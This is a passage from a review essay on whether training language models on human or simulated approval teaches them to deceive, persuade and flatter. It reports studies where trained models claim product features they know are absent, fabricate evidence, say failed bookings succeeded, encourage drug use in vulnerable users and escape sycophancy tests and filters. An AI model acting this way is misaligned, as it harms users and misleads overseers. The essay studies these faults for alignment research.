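Calling the system a model organism also concedes part of the original claim. The original paper contrasted its work with studies that used artificial set-ups, and said that the effect appeared under widely accepted rewards. The reading results no longer support that. They are still evidence that people accepted more wrong answers from these models. They also show that a persuasive style learned against a machine judge with no access to the facts also persuaded people who had some access. The critics dispute how such a model would come about in practice, but they did not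 retest its effect on people.

The programming result has held up better, although the experiment used ten students and a handmade reward. The main fault was that the reward favoured programs that pass only the simplest tests, which a developer can fix by adding tests. This supports the view that the fault is repairable in cases where someone can write more tests.

The critique is less reassuring about questions that nobody can check. A reading exercise is flawed if neither the model nor the judge can find the answer, but for many questions about what people should value, that may be normal. The original experiment may therefore resemble hard moral questions more than it resembles ordinary RLHF, though this is an analogy and the experiment didn't test moral questions.

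### Models that know better than their raters

Two linked studies of a simulated shop suggest that ignorance isn't the whole problem, because a model can mislead even when it has the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the customer couldn't. A customer might ask for a television with 8K resolution, talk to the chatbot, decide whether to buy, and then say which of two such conversations gave better service.

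A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated both the customers and the raters in this training and supplied 10,000 comparisons. As training on these comparisons continued, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The researchers varied what the trained chatbots knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often the chatbots told customers that this product had the feature they wanted.

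| What the chatbot's table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The table does not say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last row matters most for the dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment. This chatbot was given the correct answer, yet after training it gave the wrong one about two-thirds of the time. The researchers also used the probabilities it assigned to the options in a multiple-choice question to estimate what it treated as true. They concluded that training had weakened the connection between the facts and what the model told customers more than it had confused the model about the facts.

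But the raters could not check, because they gave their verdict after the conversation and before anyone opened the box. This resembles the case of the agent that hid its error messages from an evaluator reading a log, and it shows that giving the model correct information is not enough to make training safe. In the repaired reading experiment, by contrast, the judge also had the story.

The same study found that *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression, became 57.8 percentage points more frequent in the shop after training. It also became more harmful. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the value of a customer's purchase before training and 0.89 afterwards, on a scale where buying a product without the required feature scores −1.

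These figures come mostly from one model, GPT-o3-mini, judging whether another model's answers contained paltering, empty rhetoric, vague wording or unverified claims. In two checks involving 1,200 and 300 people, it agreed with the majority of human judges 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but the people often disagreed with each other. The four faults became 27 to 58 points more common in the shop, but only 8 to 10 points more common across 2,400 scenarios with a hundred kinds of AI assistant.

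*RLHS* includes a test on people, in which the researchers gave 200 participants conversations with one of two chatbots. One chatbot had learned from raters' immediate verdicts, and the other from verdicts given after the rater saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out.

| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
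| Satisfaction after learning about the product (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost the same at first, though one was giving them much worse advice. The study had no untrained chatbot for comparison, so it can't show how much of the regret came from training on immediate verdicts. It does show that changing when people give their verdict makes a large difference, which supports the reading that the fault is repairable. But the repair relies on an outcome that somebody can simulate and recognise as good or bad. People can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but they have no comparable test for a conclusion about what to value.

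### Rewarding persuasion directly

A rater's approval only partly measures persuasion, but Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) made persuasion the explicit goal in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used an existing dataset of 1,221 games based on historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In each game, a model acted as prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror. After each turn, the juror reported a probability of convicting, and the prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the total rise in that probability.

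The prosecutors were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was again a model, a larger Qwen. The juror model also searched the arguments for forbidden tactics, including *fabrication*, meaning any claim of evidence that was not on the list.

When the juror began with only a 10 per cent inclination to convict, the smaller prosecutor at first raised this by 49 points on average. After 100 training steps, the prosecutor raised it by 86 points, to near-certainty. The number of fabricated claims also rose, from about one per game to more than six. Nearly every game now contained at least one, compared with 73 per cent after training with a neutral juror. Fabrication also increased in two settings the models had not trained on: showing houses to buyers and giving nutrition advice.

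When Wei and colleagues compared tactics across 8,800 games, logical argument and fabrication were both associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward didn't require fabrication, but it also didn't distinguish it from logical argument, so training could settle on whichever was easier to find.

It is unclear whether the prosecutor models could recognise their fabrications as false. Wei and colleagues showed them their own invented claims and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. Later versions accepted more of the same fabrications as true than earlier versions, and all versions did worse when questioned during the trial than outside it. Some of the fabrication therefore looks like error rather than concealment. Extra training then made the models almost perfect at recognising fabrications, but they still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

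The other remedies had mixed results:

- Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt, and fine-tuning on clean examples, helped at first, but most of the benefit wore off during reinforcement learning.
- Subtracting a penalty for each forbidden tactic cut their number by more than half. The prosecutors became only about 26 per cent more persuasive than at the start, well short of the gain without a penalty.
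- Combining the penalty with clean examples from a stronger model gave the best results, with 60 to 72 per cent fewer forbidden tactics and a gain in persuasion of 31 to 48 per cent.

The penalties worked better against coercion than against distortion of the facts. They also relied on an auditor with the full list of evidence. As in the shop, developers could reduce the problem because they had a record of the truth and could build it into the reward.

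### Tests on people

Human studies of persuasion have found smaller effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to AI models about political issues. For part of the study, they trained a reward model on about 56,000 of these conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most.

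With open-source models, using a reward model to choose among finished replies moved opinions an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Both the training data and the opinions measured came from real people, and the drop in accuracy was clear but modest. For models that commercial developers had already trained heavily, the gain in persuasion averaged only 0.63 points. The reward model didn't alter the chatbot itself, so full reinforcement learning might have had a stronger effect.

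Hackenburg and colleagues also found signs that the falsehoods were a by-product of making models more persuasive. When they told a large model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each extra checkable claim in a conversation. The methods that made models more persuasive also led them to make more claims, and a larger share of those claims was wrong. This difference from the simulated trials, where fabrication went with larger shifts in belief, is a reason to be careful about treating model jurors as substitutes for people.

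Accuracy dropped much more between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI trained the two versions differently after they had learned to predict text, but its methods are not public, so we can't tell from this comparison whether training on human approval caused the drop.

A smaller study suggests the opposite. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) showed 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive texts. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally trained it on pairs of arguments in which one had changed readers' minds more than the other.

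Imitating arguments made the texts more persuasive, with a standardised effect of 0.30, usually considered small. The final stage, based on people's reactions, added practically nothing (0.03). Hackenburg and colleagues had found the reverse, a benefit from predicting people's reactions and none from imitation. One light round of training on a small model is a weak test, and in the same study GPT-4's texts moved readers no more than a neutral text did, so the design may have been poor at detecting modest effects. Even so, the null result is evidence against the idea that training on human reactions automatically makes a model more persuasive.

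None of these experiments trained a model on real people's verdicts, with enough information on every side, and then had people judge its wrong answers. That would be the most direct test of ordinary RLHF. The closest evidence on whether people could resist such a model comes from AI advisers that researchers prompted, rather than trained, to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

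When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they soon adjusted. The reliable adviser persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. When they weren't told the answers, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the one that was always right 38 per cent, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. A reward for persuading participants who weren't told the answers would have favoured the always-wrong adviser at least as much as the always-right one.

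## Whether sycophancy comes from what people approve of

A model can also win approval by telling people what they already believe. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or praising a person when the facts warrant correction or doubt. A sycophantic adviser can corrupt people's reflection without changing their views, because it leaves their mistakes in place. In the chain of trust, each person would then pass those mistakes on to the next.

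Sycophancy supports the early-warning reading only if raters reward it. If they do, stronger training on their ratings should make models more sycophantic. If sycophancy has another cause, developers can remove it without changing what people approve of.

### What raters rewarded

The idea that raters are responsible owes most to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now obsolete, whose developers had used human feedback in training. All five were sycophantic in four ways:

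- They praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and less when the user disliked it.
- They backed down when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer 32 per cent of the time and Claude 1.3 did so 86 per cent of the time.
- They gave fewer correct answers when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one. For Llama 2, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.
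- They discussed famous poems under the wrong poet's name if the user had made that mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked.

To see whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was scored +1 if it favoured response A, −1 if it favoured B and 0 if it favoured neither. The researchers then fitted a weight α to each feature, modelling the probability that a worker preferred A as σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …), where σ is the logistic function that reward models also use.

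This simple formula predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 points, from 50 to 56 per cent. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances, so the workers rewarded both truth and agreement, which is a problem only when the two conflict.

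Sharma and colleagues also optimised responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, because a regression on past choices can't show how training on those choices changes a model. The reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Raising N to 32 made the chosen responses less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer or repeat the user's misattribution of a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased praise and repeated misattributions both increased.

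In another version of the best-of-N test, the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. The highest-scoring responses were then consistently less sycophantic. The reward model could evidently detect much of the sycophancy, but its ordinary scores did not penalise it enough.

Their last test used 266 common misconceptions. For each, a model wrote 4,096 responses agreeing with the mistaken user, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these responses above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored them below a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored them higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as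 the misconceptions got harder.

Those crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the sycophantic responses did not flatter them. A worker who chose one probably found it convincing. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be the same weakness that led students to approve broken programs. Better-informed raters would reduce that weakness, but it would be harder to correct raters who enjoy agreement for its own sake.

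### What models bring to the training

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Later studies disagree about how much of the behaviour appears before training on human feedback. Some found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, agree with users as much as finished assistants do, while others found that base models hardly defer to users at all.

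In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) trace part of the disagreement to counting how often a model changes its answer. Whether the answer changes depends on how firmly the model held it as well as on how much weight the model gives the user. Suppose a base model prefers the right answer by a lead of 1 in log-odds, and a user's hint takes away 1.5, so the model switches. If later training raises the lead to 3, the same hint no longer changes the answer. A count of switches would suggest that training had made the model less deferential, even though the hint still reduced the lead by 1.5.

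They measured the lead and the loss separately in 13 saved versions of open models, from five families with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In some families they could compare the base model with a version that had imitated example answers, a version that had also trained on people's or AI models' preferences, and the finished product. Two kinds of sycophancy turned out to have different origins:

- *Deferring to a claim in the question* was present in every base model. The base models already gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable person's, and later training kept that order.
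- *Backing down when a user objects* was rare in base models and more common in every later version, however certain the model had been. If the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones.

A model that defers to a professor may simply have learned from text that professors are often right. Backing down from a firmly held answer because someone objects without giving a reason is closer to true sycophancy, and it comes from the training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

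But some of the versions that backed down had only imitated example answers and had not yet trained on comparisons, so comparisons can't be the only cause. The people or models that wrote the examples may have had the same deferential habits, in which case human taste influenced the models through the examples. Another study that Yao and colleagues cite found that this behaviour grows mainly during training on preferences, so it is still unclear how much each stage contributes.

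### How training enlarges a preference

Models thus start preference training with some tendency to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how the training changes that tendency in the perfectly optimised model described earlier. In that model, training weights each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the size of the penalty. Let the *optimisation strength* s be 1/β, so that the weight becomes exp(sr) and a weaker penalty means stronger optimisation.

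Take a question from a user who holds a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(sr) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average among the correcting ones. After training, the share that agrees is

p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

This is larger than p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. More generally, Shapira and colleagues proved that training changes the average amount of any behaviour by the covariance between that behaviour and exp(sr), divided by the average of exp(sr), both taken over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when agreement is positively correlated with exp(sr).

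Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correcting answer scores 0. At strength 1, m₁ is e, or about 2.72, and m₀ is 1. A model that agreed 30 per cent of the time before training will agree 0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 54 per cent of the time afterwards. One that agreed only 2 per cent of the time will agree about 5 per cent of the time. The odds of agreement grow by the same factor in both cases, but the second model has few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

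| Agreement before training | After, at strength 1 | After, at strength 3 | After, at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 90% | 98% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% | 75% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely immune, but the last two columns show that this immunity weakens as optimisation increases. A low starting rate delays the effect, but strong enough optimisation overcomes any starting rate above zero as long as agreeing answers keep scoring higher.

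They may not keep it, because the exponential gives extra weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose that agreeing answers still score 1, while nine correcting answers in ten score 0 and the tenth is a brilliant explanation that scores 5. Correcting answers then average only 0.5. At strength 0.2, agreement rises from 30 to 31 per cent. At strength 1, most answers are brilliant explanations and agreement falls to 7 per cent. Two developers using the same reward model at different strengths could therefore get opposite results, which may be one reason Sharma and colleagues' results were mixed.

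The scores come from raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues worked out that, if the standard formula fits those choices, the average score advantage of agreeing answers equals the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons without having a higher average score. For example, raters might choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth because that answer is appalling. Agreeing answers would then win 54 per cent of the time overall, but their average score would be slightly lower than that of correcting answers.

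The researchers used Sharma and colleagues' question sets to find out how often real reward models favour agreement. They had a model write 64 answers endorsing the user's error and 64 correcting it, then scored them with small public reward models trained on human comparisons. The answers endorsing the error scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the researchers applied best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A finished model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

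The same figures show that reward models favoured correction on most prompts. They may also overstate the preference for agreement, because the instructions that produced agreeing answers probably also made those answers more encouraging in tone, and the researchers did not control for that. Some of the prompts are also odd. One of the paper's examples asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that suggestion would do little harm.

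Shapira and colleagues propose correcting for sycophancy by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the worked case at strength 1, subtracting 1 would return agreement to exactly its starting rate. They did not test this correction, which requires detecting, during training, when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. Developers can do this roughly for trivia, but nobody can say which answers to penalise when the belief is a moral one that people are still examining.

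### When agreement is deserved

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, and if most users in a dataset were right, agreement would be popular for good reasons. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate warranted agreement from sycophancy. They had a language model label each claim a user made as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and then place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They counted a response as *inappropriate agreement* if it failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. In a check on 299 responses, the automated grader matched the majority of three human judges 92 per cent of the time.

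They applied it to three sets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, paid workers judged responses as if the requests were their own. On Chatbot Arena, visitors voted on replies to their own questions. Community Alignment, which several of the same researchers helped build, collected choices from people in five countries to capture diverse values.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
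|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

People preferred more agreeable responses, but much of that preference was for agreement with users who were right. Preferred responses agreed with valid factual claims more often than rejected ones did, by more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For inappropriate agreement, the gap was at most 2.3 points. Preferred responses were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 in HH-RLHF and 0.7 in Community Alignment. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

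The averages combine datasets with very different results. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that bias would be worst where the person who asks the question also judges the answers, since people who share a mistake will rate a correction lower. Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own questions, so its large gap fits the conjecture. But when those users made invalid claims and were open to criticism, they preferred the less agreeable response by 3.5 points. The datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and languages, so this comparison can't settle whether the conjecture is right.

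Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter, but their numbers are closer to Sharma and colleagues' 2023 results than this conclusion suggests. In most comparisons, both responses agreed inappropriately or neither did, so these comparisons can't show which kind people prefer. Going by their figures for the rest, people chose the inappropriately agreeable response 58 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 50 per cent in Community Alignment. Sharma and colleagues had estimated that no single feature made a response more than 56 per cent likely to be chosen. Both studies found a weak preference in the older data, and the newer study also found that collecting choices differently can nearly remove it.

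A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect on the model, because of the amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe. If people choose agreement over correction 56 per cent of the time, agreeing answers get an average advantage of 0.24. At strength 1, that would raise a 30 per cent agreement rate to only 35 per cent. At strength 10, which corresponds to the smaller penalty in the example near the start, it would raise the rate to 83 per cent. These figures are for the idealised end point and assume that corrections have no other advantage.

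Two further points limit the reassurance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the choices they analysed, and they acknowledge that data in which agreement is usually deserved might still teach a model that agreement is rewarded. Their grading is also noisy. The main grader flagged 42 per cent of responses for inappropriate agreement, while an alternative flagged 31 per cent of the same responses. The gaps were in the same direction with all three graders they tried, but random labelling errors would make a real gap look smaller.

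For reflection about values, the contested moral claims matter more than the invalid ones. On contested claims, the preferred response was more agreeable in all three datasets, by 14.7 points in HH-RLHF, 19.6 in Chatbot Arena and 3.3 in Community Alignment. Thoughtful people disagree about such claims, so it is hard to say how much of that agreement was deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that their method does not extend to questions of taste or value that have no reference answer, and that sycophancy on those questions could still do harm.

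### Replacing the raters

If sycophancy comes from human taste, developers could have AI models judge the answers instead. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this approach, since graders that follow explicit rules might avoid the biases of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the idea and found that automated graders can introduce a bias of their own.

The researchers chose 20 desirable-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for each. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers also prepared opposite instructions for every value, then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps under each set.

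In all 20 pairs, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The average rates were 39.9 and 36.9 per cent, compared with 37.9 per cent under neutral instructions. The gap was 0.3 points after 10 steps, 1.7 after 500 and almost 3 when training ended, and it was still growing. The researchers had picked values likely to cause inappropriate agreement, while 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

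The effect is modest, but it occurred without human raters. It fits the repairable-fault reading well, since a developer can read the grading instructions and delete the offending line. But someone has to look for that line first, and developers may not think to, because most of them want kindness, tact and respect for the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

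The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI states as fact that the update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. It also says that its automated tests looked good before release and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results, and it released the model because users had liked it.

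It is more cautious about why the model changed. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user ratings can favour agreeable responses and likely amplified the shift. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. It had also seen cases where stored information about a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally does.

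OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier the same week, states with less hedging that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model became overly supportive as a result. The fuller account makes a weaker claim, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that removed the ratings but kept the other changes. Many people nonetheless know the stronger version and take it as proof that thumbs-up ratings made ChatGPT a flatterer.

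Approval's role in the release is much clearer than its role in training. OpenAI asked users which of two versions of a model they liked, and shipped the one they preferred despite its own experts' doubts. This was selection by approval, much like best-of-N sampling with an N of 2, and it would have favoured a flattering model whatever had caused the flattery. A developer could therefore make the same mistake even if it removed every human rating from training.

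The quick reversal suggests that such faults can be repaired, and OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over such behaviour. But OpenAI caught this problem because the change was sudden and obvious, and users complained within days. If a model became slightly more agreeable with each release, no single change would stand out, and users might keep reporting that they liked it.

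### Profiles and newer models

Later evidence suggests that OpenAI was right to wonder about memory. In a third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 test messages, each making a doubtful claim in the voice of an invented person. When they placed a one-paragraph profile of that person before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. For GPT-4o, it rose from 28 to 46 per cent. Another person's profile in its place made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement.

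No training took place between the two conditions, so the models must already have had the tendency that the profile brought out. It is unclear whether they learned it from human approval, because text on the internet also contains many people saying what their listeners want to hear. The result is a concern for reflection that lasts years, since an assistant that helps someone for that long will presumably know a great deal about them. However, the profiles were artificially tidy, and their effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

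The differences between models were larger than the effect of the profile. These are the rates without a profile for some of the 14:

| Model | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 28% |
| Grok-4 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% |

The sycophancy rates range from almost zero to almost half. This suggests that training on approval does not make sycophancy unavoidable, and that developers who work on the problem can greatly reduce it, at least for single messages containing a doubtful claim. But none of the test's messages contains a valid claim, so a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. A Claude model also wrote the messages, which may have helped other Claude models recognise what was wrong with them.

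Other tests of newer models are less encouraging. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, in November 2026. On questions about language research, the model agreed with the user's stated opinion 71.7 per cent of the time. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement reduced this to 54.8 per cent. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a factual question, the same instructions raised the model's accuracy from 59.6 to 81.9 per cent, so it could resist much better than it did by default.

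These rates are hard to compare with Meta's. *Are You Sure You're Sure? (2026)*, an audit of another sycophancy test, cites evidence that rephrasing a user's claim as a question substantially changes the measured rate. It also warns that researchers typically use automated judges without checking them against human perception. Neither Naveed and Fain nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it is still unclear how sycophantic those models are.

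Naveed and Fain also asked people what they thought of the different versions. Two hundred participants discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Each participant used one of four versions: the default model, the one told to be accurate, a mildly sycophantic one or an extremely sycophantic one. The extremely sycophantic version kept only 8.7 per cent accuracy when the simulated user argued back.

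Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the default. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. With about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could have missed small differences. On these results, a developer who followed user satisfaction would gain nothing by making the default model more flattering, and would lower satisfaction by making it more accurate.

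## Whether models trained on users' reactions learn to steer them

Besides agreeing with users, a model could earn a thumbs-up by hiding a failure until the user has rated the conversation, or by talking the user into something that feels good only briefly. Williams and colleagues tested whether training on users' reactions would teach a model such tactics, and whether a developer would notice.

Users are easier to sway than paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will compare its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When a user gives the rating, the model's input already includes that user's messages, and perhaps notes from earlier conversations, so it can learn tricks that work on a particular kind of person.

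### Four settings with simulated users

The researchers trained a small chat model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, in repeated rounds. In each round it held thousands of conversations with users simulated by another model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training made the model's replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely, and the updated model began the next round. The conversations started from a pool of about 130,000 situations written by a Claude model, and no training run used the same one twice.

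The model learned something different in each setting:

- *Therapy talk.* Users described one of twelve problems, such as drinking, gambling or violence, and rewarded encouragement. The model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before a food critic's visit was a great idea.
- *Booking help.* The booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error. The model announced that it had made the reservation, although the error message told it not to give false information. Sometimes it tried to put the user off the trip instead.
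- *Advice on a risky action.* Users were undecided about doing something harmful, and those who went ahead came back pleased. The model learned to nudge them towards it. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medication wouldn't make a huge difference, then celebrated when the patient skipped it.
- *Politics.* The model learned to infer users' opinions from their questions and agree emphatically. It answered one question about political violence by praising Stalin.

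Harmful conversations became much more common in all four settings, and the same happened with three Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In one version of therapy talk, the rate of harmful replies to users who rewarded them reached 100 per cent on the most dangerous subjects. The automated judge was less strict about overeating and overspending, so Williams and colleagues estimate that it could have recorded a rate of at most about 85 per cent across all subjects in that version.

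They also told a trained therapy model to reason in a private scratchpad before replying, which it had not done in training. In its notes, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, it had information that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and it reasoned that the doctors were wrong. Openly exploitative reasoning was rare. Such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, but a developer who searched them for bad intentions would mostly have found concern for the user.

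### Finding the two per cent

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic, so the researchers mixed these exploitable users with others who rewarded only sound advice. Before each therapy conversation, the model saw a short profile of the user, and the profiles of exploitable users suggested that they were gullible. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It harmed exploitable users about as often as it did when they were common.

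A made-up example shows why having few exploitable users offers little protection. Suppose a harmful reply scores 9 with exploitable users and 2 with everyone else, while a sound reply scores 5 with both groups. A model that can't tell the groups apart gains from harmful replies only if more than 43 per cent of users are exploitable, but a model that can tell them apart gains 4 points whenever it gives an exploitable user the harmful reply instead of the sound one, however few such users there are.

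The model learned the harmful behaviour even when the profile didn't mention gullibility. In one version, exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the behaviour faster than before. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to work out during the conversation which users were exploitable. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those with other users. A model that mistakes other users for exploitable ones therefore also gives harmful replies to people who never rewarded them.

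### Why tests and filters missed it

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues used the sycophancy tests from the 2023 study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, along with a test for toxic language. Scores often barely moved, and the model trained to give risky advice became less sycophantic on these tests. After training on a set of users of whom 2 per cent were exploitable, the therapy model scored the same as before.

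The sycophancy tests don't trigger the behaviour because nothing in them resembles a gullible user asking about a relapse. In a discussion of their summary, the researchers guessed that adding such a user's profile to the test questions would make the scores much worse. The harmful behaviour did spread to some new situations. For example, the model trained to give risky advice also lied about bookings.

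Adding safety data helped little. The researchers tried two public datasets of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, which made up to three-quarters of the training data in some runs. In therapy conversations, the added data lowered the model's sycophancy scores without reducing the harm, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the added data had worked.

Filtering the training data worked somewhat better but still failed. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed most of the harmful ones about therapy and politics. Among the conversations that remained, however, slightly worse advice still earned slightly better ratings, and the model being trained extrapolated from this pattern to extreme advice that the filter would have removed. Eventually the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation.

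In booking tasks, the filter stopped the model from inventing reservations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had access to the failed booking and instructions to treat hidden errors as deception, but it still let these conversations through.

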